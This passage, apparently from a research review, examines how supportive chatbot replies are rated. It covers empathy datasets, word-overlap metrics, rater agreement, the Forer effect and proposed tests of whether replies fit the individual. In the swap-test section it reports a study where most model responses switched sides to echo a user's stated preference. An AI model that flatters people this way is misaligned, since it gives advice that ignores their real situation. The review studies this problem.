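A user knows whether their short answers are a sign of withdrawal or just a habit, but an outside reader has to guess. Most scores in research on supportive AI come from outside readers or from models that imitate them. Three datasets released between 2018 and 2021 shaped this research, and developers still use them to train and test supportive chatbots. They were designed to capture empathy or supportive skill, not how well a response fits the individual user.

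### EmpatheticDialogues: a feeling and a short exchange

In *Towards Empathetic Open-domain Conversation Models*, Rashkin, Smith and colleagues (2018) paid 810 crowdworkers to chat in pairs about times when they had felt a particular emotion. One worker, the speaker, chose an emotion from a list of 32, described the situation in a few sentences and then brought it up in the chat. The listener saw neither the emotion label nor the description. The resulting dataset, EmpatheticDialogues, has 24,850 conversations, averaging just over four messages each.

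In one conversation labeled "afraid", the speaker has been hearing strange noises around the house at night. The listener replies, "oh no! That's scary! What do you think it is?" The speaker doesn't know, and the listener says they're sorry and wish they could help. The listener has recognized the fear and asked a reasonable question, but the conversation ends before they can learn whether the speaker lives alone or has just left a violent partner, either of which would change what a good reply should say.

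The listeners' words mostly depended on the emotion. "Sorry", "oh" and "hear" were their three most common content words for both "sad" and "devastated". A model can learn from such data which phrases go with which feelings, but little about how to adapt advice to a person's life.

Rashkin and colleagues then asked crowdworkers to rate replies from 1 to 5 for empathy and relevance. Some of their models picked replies that listeners had written to other people. The best of these models scored 4.03 for empathy, compared with 4.19 for the replies speakers had actually received, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The gap in relevance was much clearer, at 3.98 against 4.55. Raters could apparently tell that the borrowed replies suited the conversation less well, but found them almost as empathic. A high empathy rating is therefore weak evidence that a reply fits the conversation, even when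 raters can notice a poor fit.

Some borrowed replies were badly wrong. When a parent wrote that their son had failed his exams, one model answered, "I hope you could pull your grade up!"

### EPITOME: three ways to express empathy

Sharma, Miner and colleagues (2020), in *A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support*, worked with real requests for help. They took posts and replies from the peer support network TalkLife and from mental health forums on Reddit, and trained eight crowdworkers to label 10,143 pairs. Their scheme, EPITOME, covers three ways of expressing empathy and gives each a score of 0 (absent), 1 (weak) or 2 (strong). These are their examples of replies to "I am about to have an anxiety attack":

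| | Weak | Strong |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reaction | "Everything will be fine" | "I feel really sad for you" |
| Interpretation | "I understand how you feel" | "This must be terrifying" |
| Exploration | "What happened?" | "Are you feeling alone right now?" |

A reply made up of the three strong examples would get full marks, yet it could be sent to anyone about to have an anxiety attack. If the writer were on a packed train with six colleagues, the question about feeling alone would still count as specific because it names a feeling, but the guess would be wrong. "Get off at the next stop and sit down until it passes" would probably help more, but it would score zero on all three scales because EPITOME doesn't count advice on its own as empathy.

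The crowdworkers read each post, so they could mark down a reply that misunderstood it, but they couldn't tell if a reply conflicted with something the post left out. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the empathy a reply expresses may differ from the empathy a support seeker perceives. They didn't ask the seekers because it is difficult and ethically risky, and they pointed to research that links expressed empathy to good outcomes in therapy. The figures given earlier for therapists suggest that this link is real but modest.

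*The Muddy Waters of Modeling Empathy in Language* (2025) cites a 2023 finding by Lee and others that models trained to predict empathy levels tend to ignore what the seeker wrote. A model that does this can't detect when a response doesn't fit the seeker.

### ESConv: longer conversations and the seeker's own ratings

In *Towards Emotional Support Dialog Systems*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2021) wanted examples of supporters who find out what is wrong before trying to fix it. They taught crowdworkers to explore a problem, comfort the person and then suggest action, using eight support strategies. Only 425 of 5,449 applicants passed the training. The supporters chose a strategy before writing each message, and their conversations with support seekers became the ESConv dataset. *Before and After ChatGPT* (2026), a review of dialogue systems for emotional support, counted 330 citations of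 the dataset by June 2025.

ESConv conversations average 30 messages over 23 minutes, and about a fifth of the supporters' messages are questions. Supporters therefore have a much better chance to individualize their responses than in EmpatheticDialogues, but the strategy labels don't show whether they succeed. One example of "Providing Suggestions" is advice to take a few deep breaths to calm down. The label would be equally correct if the person were nervous before an exam or had just said that breathing exercises make their panic worse.

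The seekers' own ratings are more useful. Seekers rated the supporter's helpfulness after every two messages, and the supporter's empathy and relevance at the end. They also rated how intense their negative emotion was before and after the conversation, and the average fell from 4.04 to 2.14 on a five-point scale.

That fall is hard to interpret, because Liu and colleagues used the same ratings to decide which conversations to keep. They first removed conversations that were very short or that the seeker hadn't finished, then applied quality rules that included the seeker's improvement and the relevance of the support. This left 1,053 of the original 2,472 conversations. The filtering makes sense for a collection of good examples, but it probably removed many conversations in which the support didn't fit.

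In another 130 conversations, the seeker reported no improvement but gave good ratings otherwise. The researchers concluded that most of these seekers had misread the scale, and revised the scores in 92 percent of the cases after checking the seekers' other feedback. They may well have been right, but a seeker who found the supporter kind and relevant yet felt no better would have given similar ratings.

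Liu and colleagues also tested whether the timing of a strategy matters. Users talked to one chatbot that chose its strategy based on the conversation so far and another that chose at random. In 100 comparisons, they preferred the chatbot that used the conversation 56 times and the random one 36 times. This suggests that users notice whether support suits the moment, which is one part of fit.

### Why word overlap cannot measure fit

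Researchers often tested models on these datasets by comparing each reply with the one a person had written at that point, known as the reference. A common measure is BLEU, which originated in machine translation. *Relevance of Unsupervised Metrics in Task-Oriented Dialogue for Evaluating Natural Language Generation* (2017) gives the formula:

BLEU-N = BP × exp(Σ wₙ log pₙ)

Here pₙ is the share of the reply's n-word sequences that also appear in the reference, and wₙ is the weight given to sequences of length n. BP is a penalty for replies shorter than the reference. With N = 2 and equal weights, the score is BP times the square root of p₁ × p₂.

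Suppose a supporter wrote "You should tell your wife tonight" to Martin, the depot manager who was hiding his job loss. The table compares two other replies with this reference.

| Reply | Matching words | Matching word pairs | BLEU-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You should not tell your wife tonight." | 6 of 7 | 4 of 6 | 0.76 |
| "Could today be the day she hears about the job?" | 0 of 10 | 0 of 9 | 0 |

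The first reply reverses the reference's advice and gets a high score, while the second gives much the same advice and gets nothing. The reference may also be wrong for Martin. If his wife has been violent, the reply with "not" is the safer one, but the calculation doesn't include that possibility.

Adding more references doesn't solve this. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (2016) points out that conversation allows so many reasonable replies that covering them all would take an impractical number of references. A larger set would also show only what various supporters said, without showing which reply suits this person.

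The scores can even be lower for systems that people rate higher. In *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems* (2022), three word-overlap scores had correlations between −0.71 and −0.88 with human ratings of general chat systems. When Rashkin and colleagues trained a model on EmpatheticDialogues and gave it a predicted emotion label, its average BLEU score fell from the original model's 5.01 to 4.36 (on a scale of 0 to 100), but its empathy rating rose from 2.31 to 3.16.

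### SENSE-7: users rate their own conversations

In *SENSE-7* (Suh, Le and colleagues, 2025), 109 employees of a large technology company had 695 conversations with a chatbot about real problems over about four weeks and rated every reply themselves. They rated whether the chatbot recognized their feelings, understood their point of view, responded appropriately, seemed to want to help, showed interest, considered their circumstances and built on what they had said before.

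The question about circumstances comes closest to measuring fit. In ratings of whole conversations, it averaged 3.85 out of 5, compared with 4.13 for responding appropriately. One participant, who had described sadness and possible depression, complained of "a generic response instead of tailoring a response to my needs." Another, who had asked about a conflict with a close friend, received five possible solutions and felt this was a general answer to a personal question.

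Users could also report mismatches that a transcript would not show. One person typed "simple steps to adopt", meaning leadership skills, and the chatbot answered about adopting a child. An outside reader would probably have found the answer sensible, since the message contained no hint of leadership. The same person also complained about a lack of videos and examples but had never asked the chatbot for them. The person did not get what they wanted, but it is hard to blame the chatbot for all of that.

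A single poor reply was associated with a rating about 0.66 points lower for the whole conversation, after controlling for the model, the topic and the user's characteristics. An average over many replies can therefore hide the one that mattered most to the user.

Suh and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o could predict the users' ratings from the transcripts. On a five-level scale, it chose the right rating 48.7 percent of the time, but always guessing "very good" would have been right 47 percent of the time. Its guess was within one level in 96 percent of cases, but always guessing "good" would have been within one level 97 percent of the time, because 652 of the 672 test conversations were rated "neutral" or higher. GPT-4o did rank the conversations better than chance, with a correlation of 0.37. Newer models may do better, but transcripts don't include wishes that users never typed.

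The seven ratings were also so closely correlated that they worked almost like one scale. Someone who likes a reply may give it a high score for considering their circumstances without checking whether it did. The sample is also limited, since the participants were mostly positive about AI and only 30 percent of the conversations were about personal issues.

### HEART: people and models answer the same person

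Comparisons of human and AI support are often unfair because the two sides answer different messages or have different amounts of information. *HEART* (2026) avoids this by giving both sides the same conversations, 280 unfinished ones from ESConv and 20 in which the seeker was rewritten as angry or resistant. Three people and more than a dozen models were each told to write the supporter's next message in one to three sentences. Judges then compared the messages in pairs without knowing who had written them.

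Human judges preferred the AI message in 46.8 percent of comparisons with human messages, and the human message in 35.8 percent. The rest were ties. This agrees with the pooled ratings described earlier, which also favored AI, and here the person and the model responded to the same conversation.

The benchmark also includes an attunement score, which covers whether a message follows the details of the conversation instead of offering generic reassurance. AI judges scored GPT-5 at 91 out of 100 and the best human messages at 51. This is evidence that AI replies need not be generic, at least when the conversation already includes the relevant details. However, Hippocratic AI made the benchmark and has a stake in the results. Its own model, Polaris 4.0, came second overall.

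The AI and human judges agreed on 78.7 percent of comparisons, almost as often as human judges agreed with each other. When they disagreed, the AI judges were more likely to favor warm messages with nothing specific to the conversation, such as "I'm really sorry you're feeling this way. That sounds really tough." Developers who train a chatbot to score well with such judges could make its support more generic without noticing.

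The ESConv supporters' original messages came last, winning only 11 percent of their comparisons. Yet support seekers in ESConv had rated the help they received as good or excellent about 80 percent of the time. The two results can both be true because the judges were choosing the better of two messages to somebody else, while the seekers were reporting whether a message had helped them and were not asked to compare it with an alternative.

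Another way to test whether models use context is to vary it. *AEQ-Bench* (2026), a test for models that process speech, includes the same recorded sentence in different contexts that change its meaning. A rater who sees the context should notice when a reply ignores it.

### How well judges agree

Agreement between raters is easy to overstate. If two people each call half of all replies empathic at random, they will agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance:

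κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

If two raters agree on 70 percent of replies and would agree on 50 percent by chance, kappa is (0.7 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.4. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Weighted kappa is for scales with several levels, and it treats a three-point gap between raters as much worse than a one-point gap. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the average squared gap between the raters to the average squared gap expected by chance.

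In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) took 50 conversations from each of four datasets, including EmpatheticDialogues and EPITOME. Three communication experts, a varying number of crowdworkers and several language models answered 21 questions about the support in these conversations. The median weighted kappa between experts was 0.58. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the experts about as well (0.60), but crowdworkers agreed with them much less (0.33).

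The experts agreed most about features they could point to in the text. Their median kappa was 0.77 for how much practical advice a reply gave and 0.76 for whether it explored the seeker's experience. It was only 0.29 for whether a reply communicated an understanding of the seeker's feelings and experiences, which is closer to whether the reply suits the person. Kumar and colleagues conclude that models are generally reliable judges where experts are. This makes models useful for counting questions or pieces of advice, but it doesn't show that they can recognize a reply that suits the person.

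Expertise helped raters judge one kind of general reply. In one conversation, a supporter wrote, "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts called this dismissive because it treated the person's trouble as something everyone goes through. The crowdworkers disagreed among themselves, and one thought the reply validated the person's emotions.

For one dataset, the researchers also had ratings from the people who had described their troubles. On six questions, such as whether the reply made them feel understood, their ratings agreed more with crowd ratings (median kappa 0.33) than with expert ratings (0.11).

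The experts may still have understood what helps, because kappa also falls when one rater is stricter than another. If a seeker rates three replies 5, 6 and 7 out of 7 and an expert rates them 2, 3 and 4, they rank the replies in the same order. But the average squared gap between their ratings is 9, compared with about 10.3 expected by chance, so kappa is only 0.13. Crowdworkers gave higher average ratings than experts on 18 of the 21 questions. Kumar and colleagues suggest that crowdworkers and seekers may both have been generous out of politeness, which would make them look more alike than they are. The comparison also rests on at most 50 conversations.

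Clinical training doesn't give raters the missing information about a person either. In *Assessing the Quality of Mental Health Support in LLM Responses*, Badawi, Laskar and colleagues (2026) had two raters with psychiatric training score 4,500 AI replies to 500 messages. The replies averaged 4.29 out of 5 overall, 4.89 for safety and 3.80 for guidance. The raters saw each person's message but couldn't ask questions or find out what happened next. They could recognize unsafe or vague guidance, but couldn't tell when otherwise sound guidance was wrong for the person who wrote the message.

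Raters differ even when they have the same information. In Festor and colleagues' experiment on relationship advice, differences between raters accounted for 27 to 32 percent of the variation in scores, and differences between texts for only 19 to 22 percent. Some people give higher scores to everything. About half of the variation remained unexplained. It would include both chance and any tendency for a particular text to suit a particular reader, which an average score can't show.

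### When a general reply feels personal

People can mistake a general statement for a personal one, so a support seeker's judgment of a response may be unreliable, even though the seeker knows the circumstances and has to live with the advice.

In an experiment published in 1949, the psychologist Bertram Forer gave 39 of his students a personality test. A week later he gave each student a written sketch with their name on it, supposedly based on their answers. On average, they rated its accuracy at about 4.3 on a scale from 0 to 5. Forer then revealed that everyone had received the same sketch, which he had put together mostly from an astrology book. The students had all read, among other things, that they tended to be critical of themselves and had a good deal of unused ability.

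Psychologists call this the Forer effect or the Barnum effect. Paul Meehl popularized the second name, which refers to the showman P. T. Barnum. Later experiments found that people accept such descriptions more readily when the descriptions are flattering and when people believe they were written specifically for them.

Supportive replies often meet both conditions. A chatbot might tell someone after a failed presentation, "You hold yourself to a high standard, and part of you knows you did better than it felt." Most people would probably recognize themselves in this. If the reply also mentions details from the person's message, such as the quarterly figures and the new director, the person has good reason to believe that the rest is about them too. The participants who felt heard in Bergner and colleagues' study may have responded similarly to replies that the AI wrote without knowing anything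 about them.

Most people criticize themselves at times, so the statement was true of most of the students. Their mistake was to take its truth as evidence that the test had revealed something about them. A support seeker can make the same mistake by assuming that because a reply describes their feelings accurately, its advice takes their situation into account.

The comparison is limited, partly because Forer ignored his students' answers, while a chatbot processes the message and its reply may be as personal as it feels. Also, a personality sketch is supposed to inform, but a supportive reply may only need to comfort, and research on therapists' empathy suggests that feeling understood may be a benefit in itself. If Martin feels less ashamed after reading that anyone would struggle in his position, it hardly matters that the sentence would suit thousands of other people.

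It matters more when he acts on the advice. He might give five stars to a reply that tells him to lean on his wife, and discover the problem with that advice only that evening. A rating given right after the conversation can measure comfort, but it comes too early to measure whether the advice worked.

Researchers could test for a Forer effect by giving support seekers two replies, one written for them and one written for a stranger with the same kind of trouble. They would first need to remove names and details repeated from the seekers' messages, since these would reveal which reply was theirs. If seekers rated both replies equally, their own reply probably wasn't individualized in any way they could notice. The borrowed replies in Rashkin and colleagues' experiment came close to this design, but people other than the support seekers rated them.

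*EmoHarbor* takes another route and gives the judge a profile of the person, an approach discussed later. The table compares the ratings described here.

| Dataset or study | Who rates | What the rater knows | Can the score detect misfit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EmpatheticDialogues | Crowdworkers | A short conversation | Only a clash with the conversation, and relevance shows it better than empathy |
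| EPITOME | Trained crowdworkers | One post and one reply | Only a misreading of the post |
| ESConv | Support seekers | Their own circumstances | Partly, but the researchers removed many unsuccessful conversations |
| SENSE-7 | Chatbot users | Their own circumstances and unstated wishes | Yes, if the user notices it at the time |
| *HEART* | Outside people and AI models | The conversation so far | Only a clash with the conversation |
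| Kumar and colleagues | Experts, crowdworkers and AI models, with some self-reports | The conversation; for self-reports, their own circumstances | Outside judges only from the text; self-reports if the seeker notices it |

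## Tests of whether a response depends on the person

Testing whether a reply depends on its recipient requires comparing replies to different people. Psychologists developed methods for this kind of comparison in the 1950s, while studying how well people understand one another.

### Knowing people in general and knowing one person

In a typical study of the early 1950s, a judge guessed how several people had each answered a questionnaire, and researchers treated accurate guesses as a sign of empathy. Cronbach (1954) showed in *Processes Affecting "Understanding of Others" and "Assumed Similarity"* that a judge can guess well just by knowing how most people answer.

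If x is a person's actual answer and y is the judge's guess, the average squared error over all people and questions has four parts:

average of (y − x)² = E² + DE² + SA² + DA²

| Part | What the judge gets wrong |
|---|---|
| Elevation (E) | The overall average of everyone's answers |
| Differential elevation (DE) | Whose answers are higher or lower than other people's overall |
| Stereotype accuracy (SA) | Which questions get higher or lower answers from most people |
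| Differential accuracy (DA) | How one person departs from the usual pattern, after allowing for the other parts |

All four parts measure error, despite the word "accuracy" in two of the names, so smaller is better.

Suppose two bereaved people rate their sadness and relief out of 7. Ruth's husband had dementia for seven years before he died, and she gives 5 for sadness and 5 for relief. Daniel's brother died in a car crash, and he gives 7 and 1. A judge who knows only the averages guesses 6 and 3 for both, so the average squared error is 2.5. Elevation and stereotype accuracy add nothing to this error, because the judge has the averages exactly right. All of it comes from missing how Ruth and Daniel differ, with differential elevation adding 0.25 and differential accuracy adding 2.25.

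Cronbach illustrated the method with eight applicants for an interviewing job, who interviewed one another and guessed each other's answers. They were good at guessing which questions got high or low answers, with an average correlation above 0.7, but generally poor at telling people apart. Cronbach acknowledged that eight people are too few to generalize from.

Cronbach's algebra also supports the earlier advice to move only part of the way from the average toward a guess. The weaker the correlation between a judge's guesses and people's true scores, the less the guesses should vary from person to person. He concluded that teachers who know little about their pupils should probably teach to suit the typical pupil. He cited evidence that judges predict a stranger's answers better when they describe a typical member of the stranger's group than when they try to describe the individual.

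Psychologists now often distinguish between normative accuracy, which is how well an impression matches the average person, and distinctive accuracy, which is how well it matches what sets this person apart. *Who Did I Swipe On?*, a study of online dating, separates them by subtracting the average person's answers from each individual's. *Is what is beautiful good and still more accurately understood?*, on first impressions, uses this model:

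judge's rating = b₀ + b₁ × (average answer) + b₂ × (this person's answer − average answer) + error

Here b₁ measures normative accuracy and b₂ measures distinctive accuracy. The judge who guessed the averages for Ruth and Daniel has a b₁ of 1 and a b₂ of 0.

*The Cost of Forming More Accurate Impressions* presents a theory predicting that people who try to be accurate will notice more of what is unique about a person but rely less on what is true of most people. They may therefore judge the person's typical traits less accurately. A chatbot instructed to personalize its support might show the same tradeoff.

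### Three bereaved people and three replies

The same reasoning applies to supportive replies. Suppose Meera joins Ruth and Daniel. Her father has died in India, and her employer won't give her leave for the funeral. A chatbot writes one reply for each of them, and each person rates how well all three replies would fit them, from 1 to 7. These invented scores compare a general system with a tailored one.

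| Reply written for | Fit to Ruth | Fit to Daniel | Fit to Meera |
|---|---|---|---|
| **General system** | | | |
| Ruth | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Daniel | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Meera | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| **Tailored system** | | | |
| Ruth | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Daniel | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Meera | 3 | 3 | 6 |

Both systems average 6 for the intended person, so an ordinary rating study would call them equal. The difference appears when the other cells are included:

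dependence = average of the diagonal cells − average of the other cells

Subtracting the off-diagonal average from the diagonal average gives 6 − 6 = 0 for the general system and 6 − 3 = 3 for the tailored one. The subtraction also removes the effects of writing quality and rater generosity. A better-written reply to Meera raises every score in her row, and Daniel raises every score in his column if he rates generously. Each row and column has one diagonal cell and two others, so these gains raise both averages equally and cancel out.

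A dependence of 3 doesn't mean that the tailored system helps more, since all three people rated the reply they received 6 with either system. A third system with 4 on the diagonal and 1 elsewhere would also have a dependence of 3, but all three people would be worse off. Researchers therefore also need to report the average rating people give the replies intended for them.

Repeating a person's details can also make a general reply look individualized. Suppose the general system adds "I'm so sorry about your husband" to Ruth's reply. Daniel and Meera might rate it 3 because neither has lost a husband, even though the rest would suit them. To prevent this, researchers can mask such details before anyone rates the replies, for example by changing "your husband" to "the person who died". The general reply would then score about 6 with everyone again. A reply telling Ruth that relief after a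 long illness is common, and doesn't mean she loved him any less, would probably still fit her better than it fits Daniel.

A response could easily pass some published checks by repeating details about the person. *SocialSim* (2025), which generates emotional support conversations, checks whether the dialogue contains information from the support seeker's profile and counts this as evidence of tailoring. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026), a test of personalized assistants, has stricter criteria, which include using the relevant current preference without sounding "like a pasted profile" and serving a person's deeper motivation without naming it.

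Support seekers themselves are the best people to fill in the table. Each could rate their own reply and a few written for others. The test for a Forer effect described earlier, in which a seeker rates one reply of each kind, is the smallest version of this. Simulated users are cheaper, but Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) warn in *When Seekers Are Hard to Help* that they tend to behave like average, cooperative people unless researchers control them closely. If simulated versions of Ruth, Daniel and Meera all react alike, even a well-tailored system will appear general.

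### The swap test

A swap test keeps the person's problem the same, changes their circumstances, and checks whether the reply changes as it should. It needs at least one change that should affect the reply and one that shouldn't. For example, if a woman has just lost her job, the reply should change if her visa depends on that job.

1. **Write the message and a profile.** The message is "I lost my job on Friday and I haven't slept since." The profile says that she lives in Leeds and needs an employer to sponsor her visa.
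2. **Make a relevant change.** In another version, she is a British citizen.
3. **Make an irrelevant change.** In a third, she still needs sponsorship but lives in Bristol.
4. **Decide what should happen.** With the visa, a good reply should tell her to find out quickly how long she has to find a new sponsor. Her city should make no difference to this.
5. **Collect several replies to each version**, such as ten.
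6. **Mask repeated details and compare the advice.** The judge shouldn't know which version produced which reply.

Suppose the results look like this:

| Version | Replies that give the urgent advice |
|---|---|
| Needs sponsorship, lives in Leeds | 9 of 10 |
| British citizen, lives in Leeds | 1 of 10 |
| Needs sponsorship, lives in Bristol | 8 of 10 |

The advice depends on the visa and not noticeably on the city, as it should. If the chatbot had written "Losing a job while on a sponsored visa must be frightening" and then advised her to rest, comparing the full texts would have shown a difference from the citizen's reply, but comparing the masked advice would not.

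Several replies are necessary because language models select words partly at random, so two replies can differ even when nothing about the person has changed. *From Language to Country to Valence* (2026), an audit of stereotypes in language models, calculates how misleading this can be. It repeatedly asks a model to choose between two options and measures how far the choices depart from an even split:

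B = 2 × |X − k/2| / k

Here k is the number of tries and X is the number of times the model chooses the stereotypical option. B is 0 for an even split and 1 when every choice is the same. With ten tries, a model that chose between the two options at random with equal odds would have an average B of about 0.25, and its B would be above zero about three times in four.

In the visa example, researchers can randomly divide the 20 replies for the visa holder and the citizen in Leeds into two groups of ten. A gap as large as 9 against 1 would arise in about one of every 900 such divisions. A gap as large as 7 against 3 would arise about 18 percent of the time, so it would be weak evidence that the visa mattered. Even with the model's random word selection turned off, a trivial rewording of the profile might change the reply, so testing several wordings would be safer.

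Adding any profile may also change a reply, regardless of the profile's content. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), a study of sycophancy, therefore includes conditions with no identity, an identity that matches the conversation, and one that doesn't. *UXBench Pro* (2026) uses scrambled profiles as a similar control.

*Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) shows why the test must specify the right change in advance. It took 1,000 questions that had produced sycophantic answers and repeated them under 20 conditions with different personal information. The sycophancy was a general tendency for 57.8 percent of the questions and specific to a profile for only 5.5 percent. In a related test, when the preference stated in a profile was reversed, 94.8 percent of the responses switched sides. Those responses depended on the person, but only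 because they repeated what the person already thought. Similarly, a chatbot could tell Martin to wait if he wanted to wait, and to tell his wife if he wanted to tell her, without understanding his situation.

The earlier studies that added race, income or immigration status to otherwise identical messages were swap tests in which most of the changes should not have affected the response. A complete test also needs a change that should affect it, and comparing one system with another cannot replace that. *MindTailor* (Han, Cho and Bak, 2026) made such a comparison. Its system reads a person's Reddit posts from the previous year, writes a case formulation and uses it to answer a new post. AI judges preferred these replies to those of a simpler system with the same history in 53 to 98 percent of comparisons, depending on the models involved.

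Both systems had the person's history, so these wins show which replies the judges preferred, not how much the advice depended on the person. A swap test would change one fact in the history at a time, mask details that the replies repeat from it, and check whether the advice changed only when the fact mattered.

Researchers can also use a swap to test the judge. They keep a reply the same, reverse the recipient's needs and check whether the score changes. A judge whose scores didn't change would produce a table like the general system's, whichever system wrote the replies. In *EMPA*, Zhang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this problem by giving each simulated user particular needs and scoring whether the support meets them over a whole conversation, rather than how strongly it expresses empathy.

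### The matching test

In a matching test, a judge reads a reply and picks its recipient from several profiles. With three profiles, a judge who guessed would be right about 10 times in 30 replies. Twelve correct answers could easily be due to chance, but 18 would be about three standard deviations above the expected 10.

The test can proceed as follows:

1. Choose people with the same kind of trouble but different relevant circumstances.
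2. Generate several replies for each of them.
3. Mask names, places, relationships and other repeated facts, but keep the advice.
4. Show each reply with all the profiles, in random order, and let the judge answer "can't tell".
5. Compare the share of correct matches with the share expected from guessing.

Without masking, a judge could identify Ruth's reply from the word "husband" alone. But masking advice such as "Ask your employer in writing for unpaid leave" would remove what the test is meant to detect, because that advice points to Meera by fitting her situation. Researchers could instead reduce each reply to a plain list of its recommendations and its claims about the person's feelings. They could also run the test on replies from a system that never saw the profiles. If judges still beat chance, they are relying on something other than tailoring.

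No published study appears to have done this with supportive replies. The closest tests mostly measure whether a text sounds like a particular person. *Panza* (2024), on an AI that learns to write emails in its user's style, had four participants read replies to 24 prompts and match each reply to one of four people. The researchers chose prompts that would not draw out sensitive personal information and tried to keep identifying details such as names out of the replies. *Automated Evaluation of Personalized Text Generation using Large Language Models* (2023) also measures personalization by how likely it is that a particular user wrote the text. An AI could do well on such a test by copying Daniel's short sentences, without knowing what would help him.

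In *mimeo* (2026), an AI gave advice in the manner of particular experts, and judges picked the expert from four names. On short questions, the judges did better than the 25 percent expected by chance. When the researchers added about 7,000 characters of material about the task, accuracy fell by 18 to 23 percentage points but stayed above chance. A detailed account of someone's trouble might similarly hide the effect of their profile, since most of what makes the reply specific would already be in the message.

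Replies may be well tailored even when readers cannot match them to the people they were written for. In *PosterMate* (2025), AI personas gave feedback on poster designs, and people struggled to tell which persona had suggested a theme. The researchers point out that one theme may satisfy several personas. Similarly, if Ruth and Daniel both need someone to sit with them this evening, two well-tailored replies may give identical advice.

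### The likelihood measure

A likelihood measure doesn't need a human judge. It uses the probabilities that a language model assigns to each token, which is a word or word fragment, and compares how probable a reply is with and without the person's details:

score = [ln P(reply | message, profile) − ln P(reply | message)] / number of tokens

P is the probability of the whole reply, calculated by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. A score near zero means the profile made little difference.

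Suppose a model uses ten tokens to advise the visa holder to check her deadline. If each token has a probability of 0.5 with her profile and 0.25 without it, the score is ln 2, or about 0.69. The advice as a whole is about 1,000 times more likely with her profile than without it.

A general reply of 20 tokens might include four that repeat details from her profile. Each of those four has a probability of 0.8 with the profile and 0.01 without it, and the other 16 are equally likely either way. The reply scores 4 × ln 80 / 20, or about 0.88, which is higher than the score for the useful advice only because the reply copied four tokens.

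Replacing the details with neutral words before calculating the probabilities brings the general reply's score down to about zero. Leaving the four tokens out of the sum isn't enough, because if the reply has mentioned a visa, the model can use that mention to predict the advice that follows, even without the profile. This would hide real tailoring.

Any extra text can change the probabilities, so a better comparison replaces "no profile" with the profiles of other people who have the same problem. This produces the same kind of table as before, with log probabilities instead of ratings.

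The measure can show that a reply depends on information about the person, but not that it suits them. Telling a model that someone is 58 may make "you have nothing left to prove" more likely, which would raise the score even though the reply relies on a stereotype. Many companies also don't reveal the probabilities their chatbots assign to replies. Researchers could score the replies with an open model, but the result would then reflect that model's probabilities instead of the chatbot's. As with matching, there appears to be no published likelihood test of supportive replies.

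### Predicting average and individual emotions

Researchers have more often tested a related ability, predicting how a particular person feels. A chatbot that assumes everyone reacts like the average person is likely to comfort Ruth for the wrong feeling.

*GPT-4 Emulates Average-Human Emotional Cognition from a Third-Person Perspective* (Tak and Gratch, 2024) includes an experiment with 1,200 descriptions of events, written by the people who experienced them. The writers had answered 21 questions about how they saw the event, and five readers had guessed those answers. GPT-4 guessed them too. On 20 of the 21 questions, its guesses agreed more with the readers' average guess than with the writer's own answer. The table shows some of the results, measured with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

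| Question about the event | GPT-4 and average reader | GPT-4 and author | Average reader and author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was it pleasant? | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Was it urgent? | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| Did it take effort to deal with? | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Could the author accept its consequences? | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

Part of the gap may come from averaging, which removes much of the noise in the readers' answers but not in the author's. GPT-4 also predicted most of the authors' answers about as well as the average reader did, so the problem isn't unique to AI. Both did poorly on the question about accepting the consequences, and that question may matter a lot when someone needs support.

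Describing a person to a language model doesn't reliably make its responses fit that person. *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* (2024) found that in one dataset, personal characteristics explained up to 9 percent of the variation in people's answers, but giving them to language models improved predictions by only about 1 percent on average.

*Persona-E²* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a newer dataset, focuses on events that people react to differently. In it, 36 students each read descriptions of 3,111 events and chose how they would feel from six emotions or "neutral". The researchers grouped the students by personality and selected events on which each group had a fairly clear reaction. GPT-5.1's best guess matched the group's reaction 29 percent of the time without personality information, 27 percent with it, and 31 percent when the model also reasoned step by step.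 These differences are too small to show that the information helped. The correct answers were the reactions of personality groups, so even a perfect score would not have shown that the model could predict an individual's reaction.

Yang and colleagues asked five trained reviewers to choose among GPT-5.1's explanations. The reviewers preferred those written with detailed personality scores 70 percent of the time for plausibility and 79 percent for consistency with the person. The scores made the explanations much more convincing but barely changed the accuracy of the predictions. Outside readers could likewise overrate a supportive reply if it mentions that someone is a perfectionist.

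Hu and Collier (2025), in *iNews*, come closer to testing predictions about individuals. They asked 291 people in Britain to rate their reactions to Facebook news posts, and collected information about their backgrounds, personalities and news habits. This information explained 15.2 percent of the variation in how strongly people reacted, slightly more than the posts did (13.1 percent).

Seven models then predicted the reactions of 30 of these people on a seven-point scale. Without personal information, most models were within one point more than 70 percent of the time, but Hu and Collier note that always guessing the average would probably do about as well. Exact predictions are therefore a better test. These are the results for Gemini 1.5 Pro, working from written descriptions of the posts:

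| Information about the person | Exact predictions |
|---|---|
| None | 29.4% |
| Background and personality | 36.4% |
| 32 of the person's earlier ratings | 42.1% |
| Both | 44.4% |

Personal information didn't help every model. GPT-4o's score on the same task fell from 31.4 to 27.5 percent when it received background and personality details. The person's earlier reactions helped Gemini more than a profile did, but only when it had enough of them. With four, its predictions were less accurate than with none. Reacting to news is very different from grieving, so these percentages don't apply to emotional support. But the results suggest that a chatbot would learn more from how Ruth has responded to earlier events than from her age and a personality test.

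## Judging support with and without knowledge of the person

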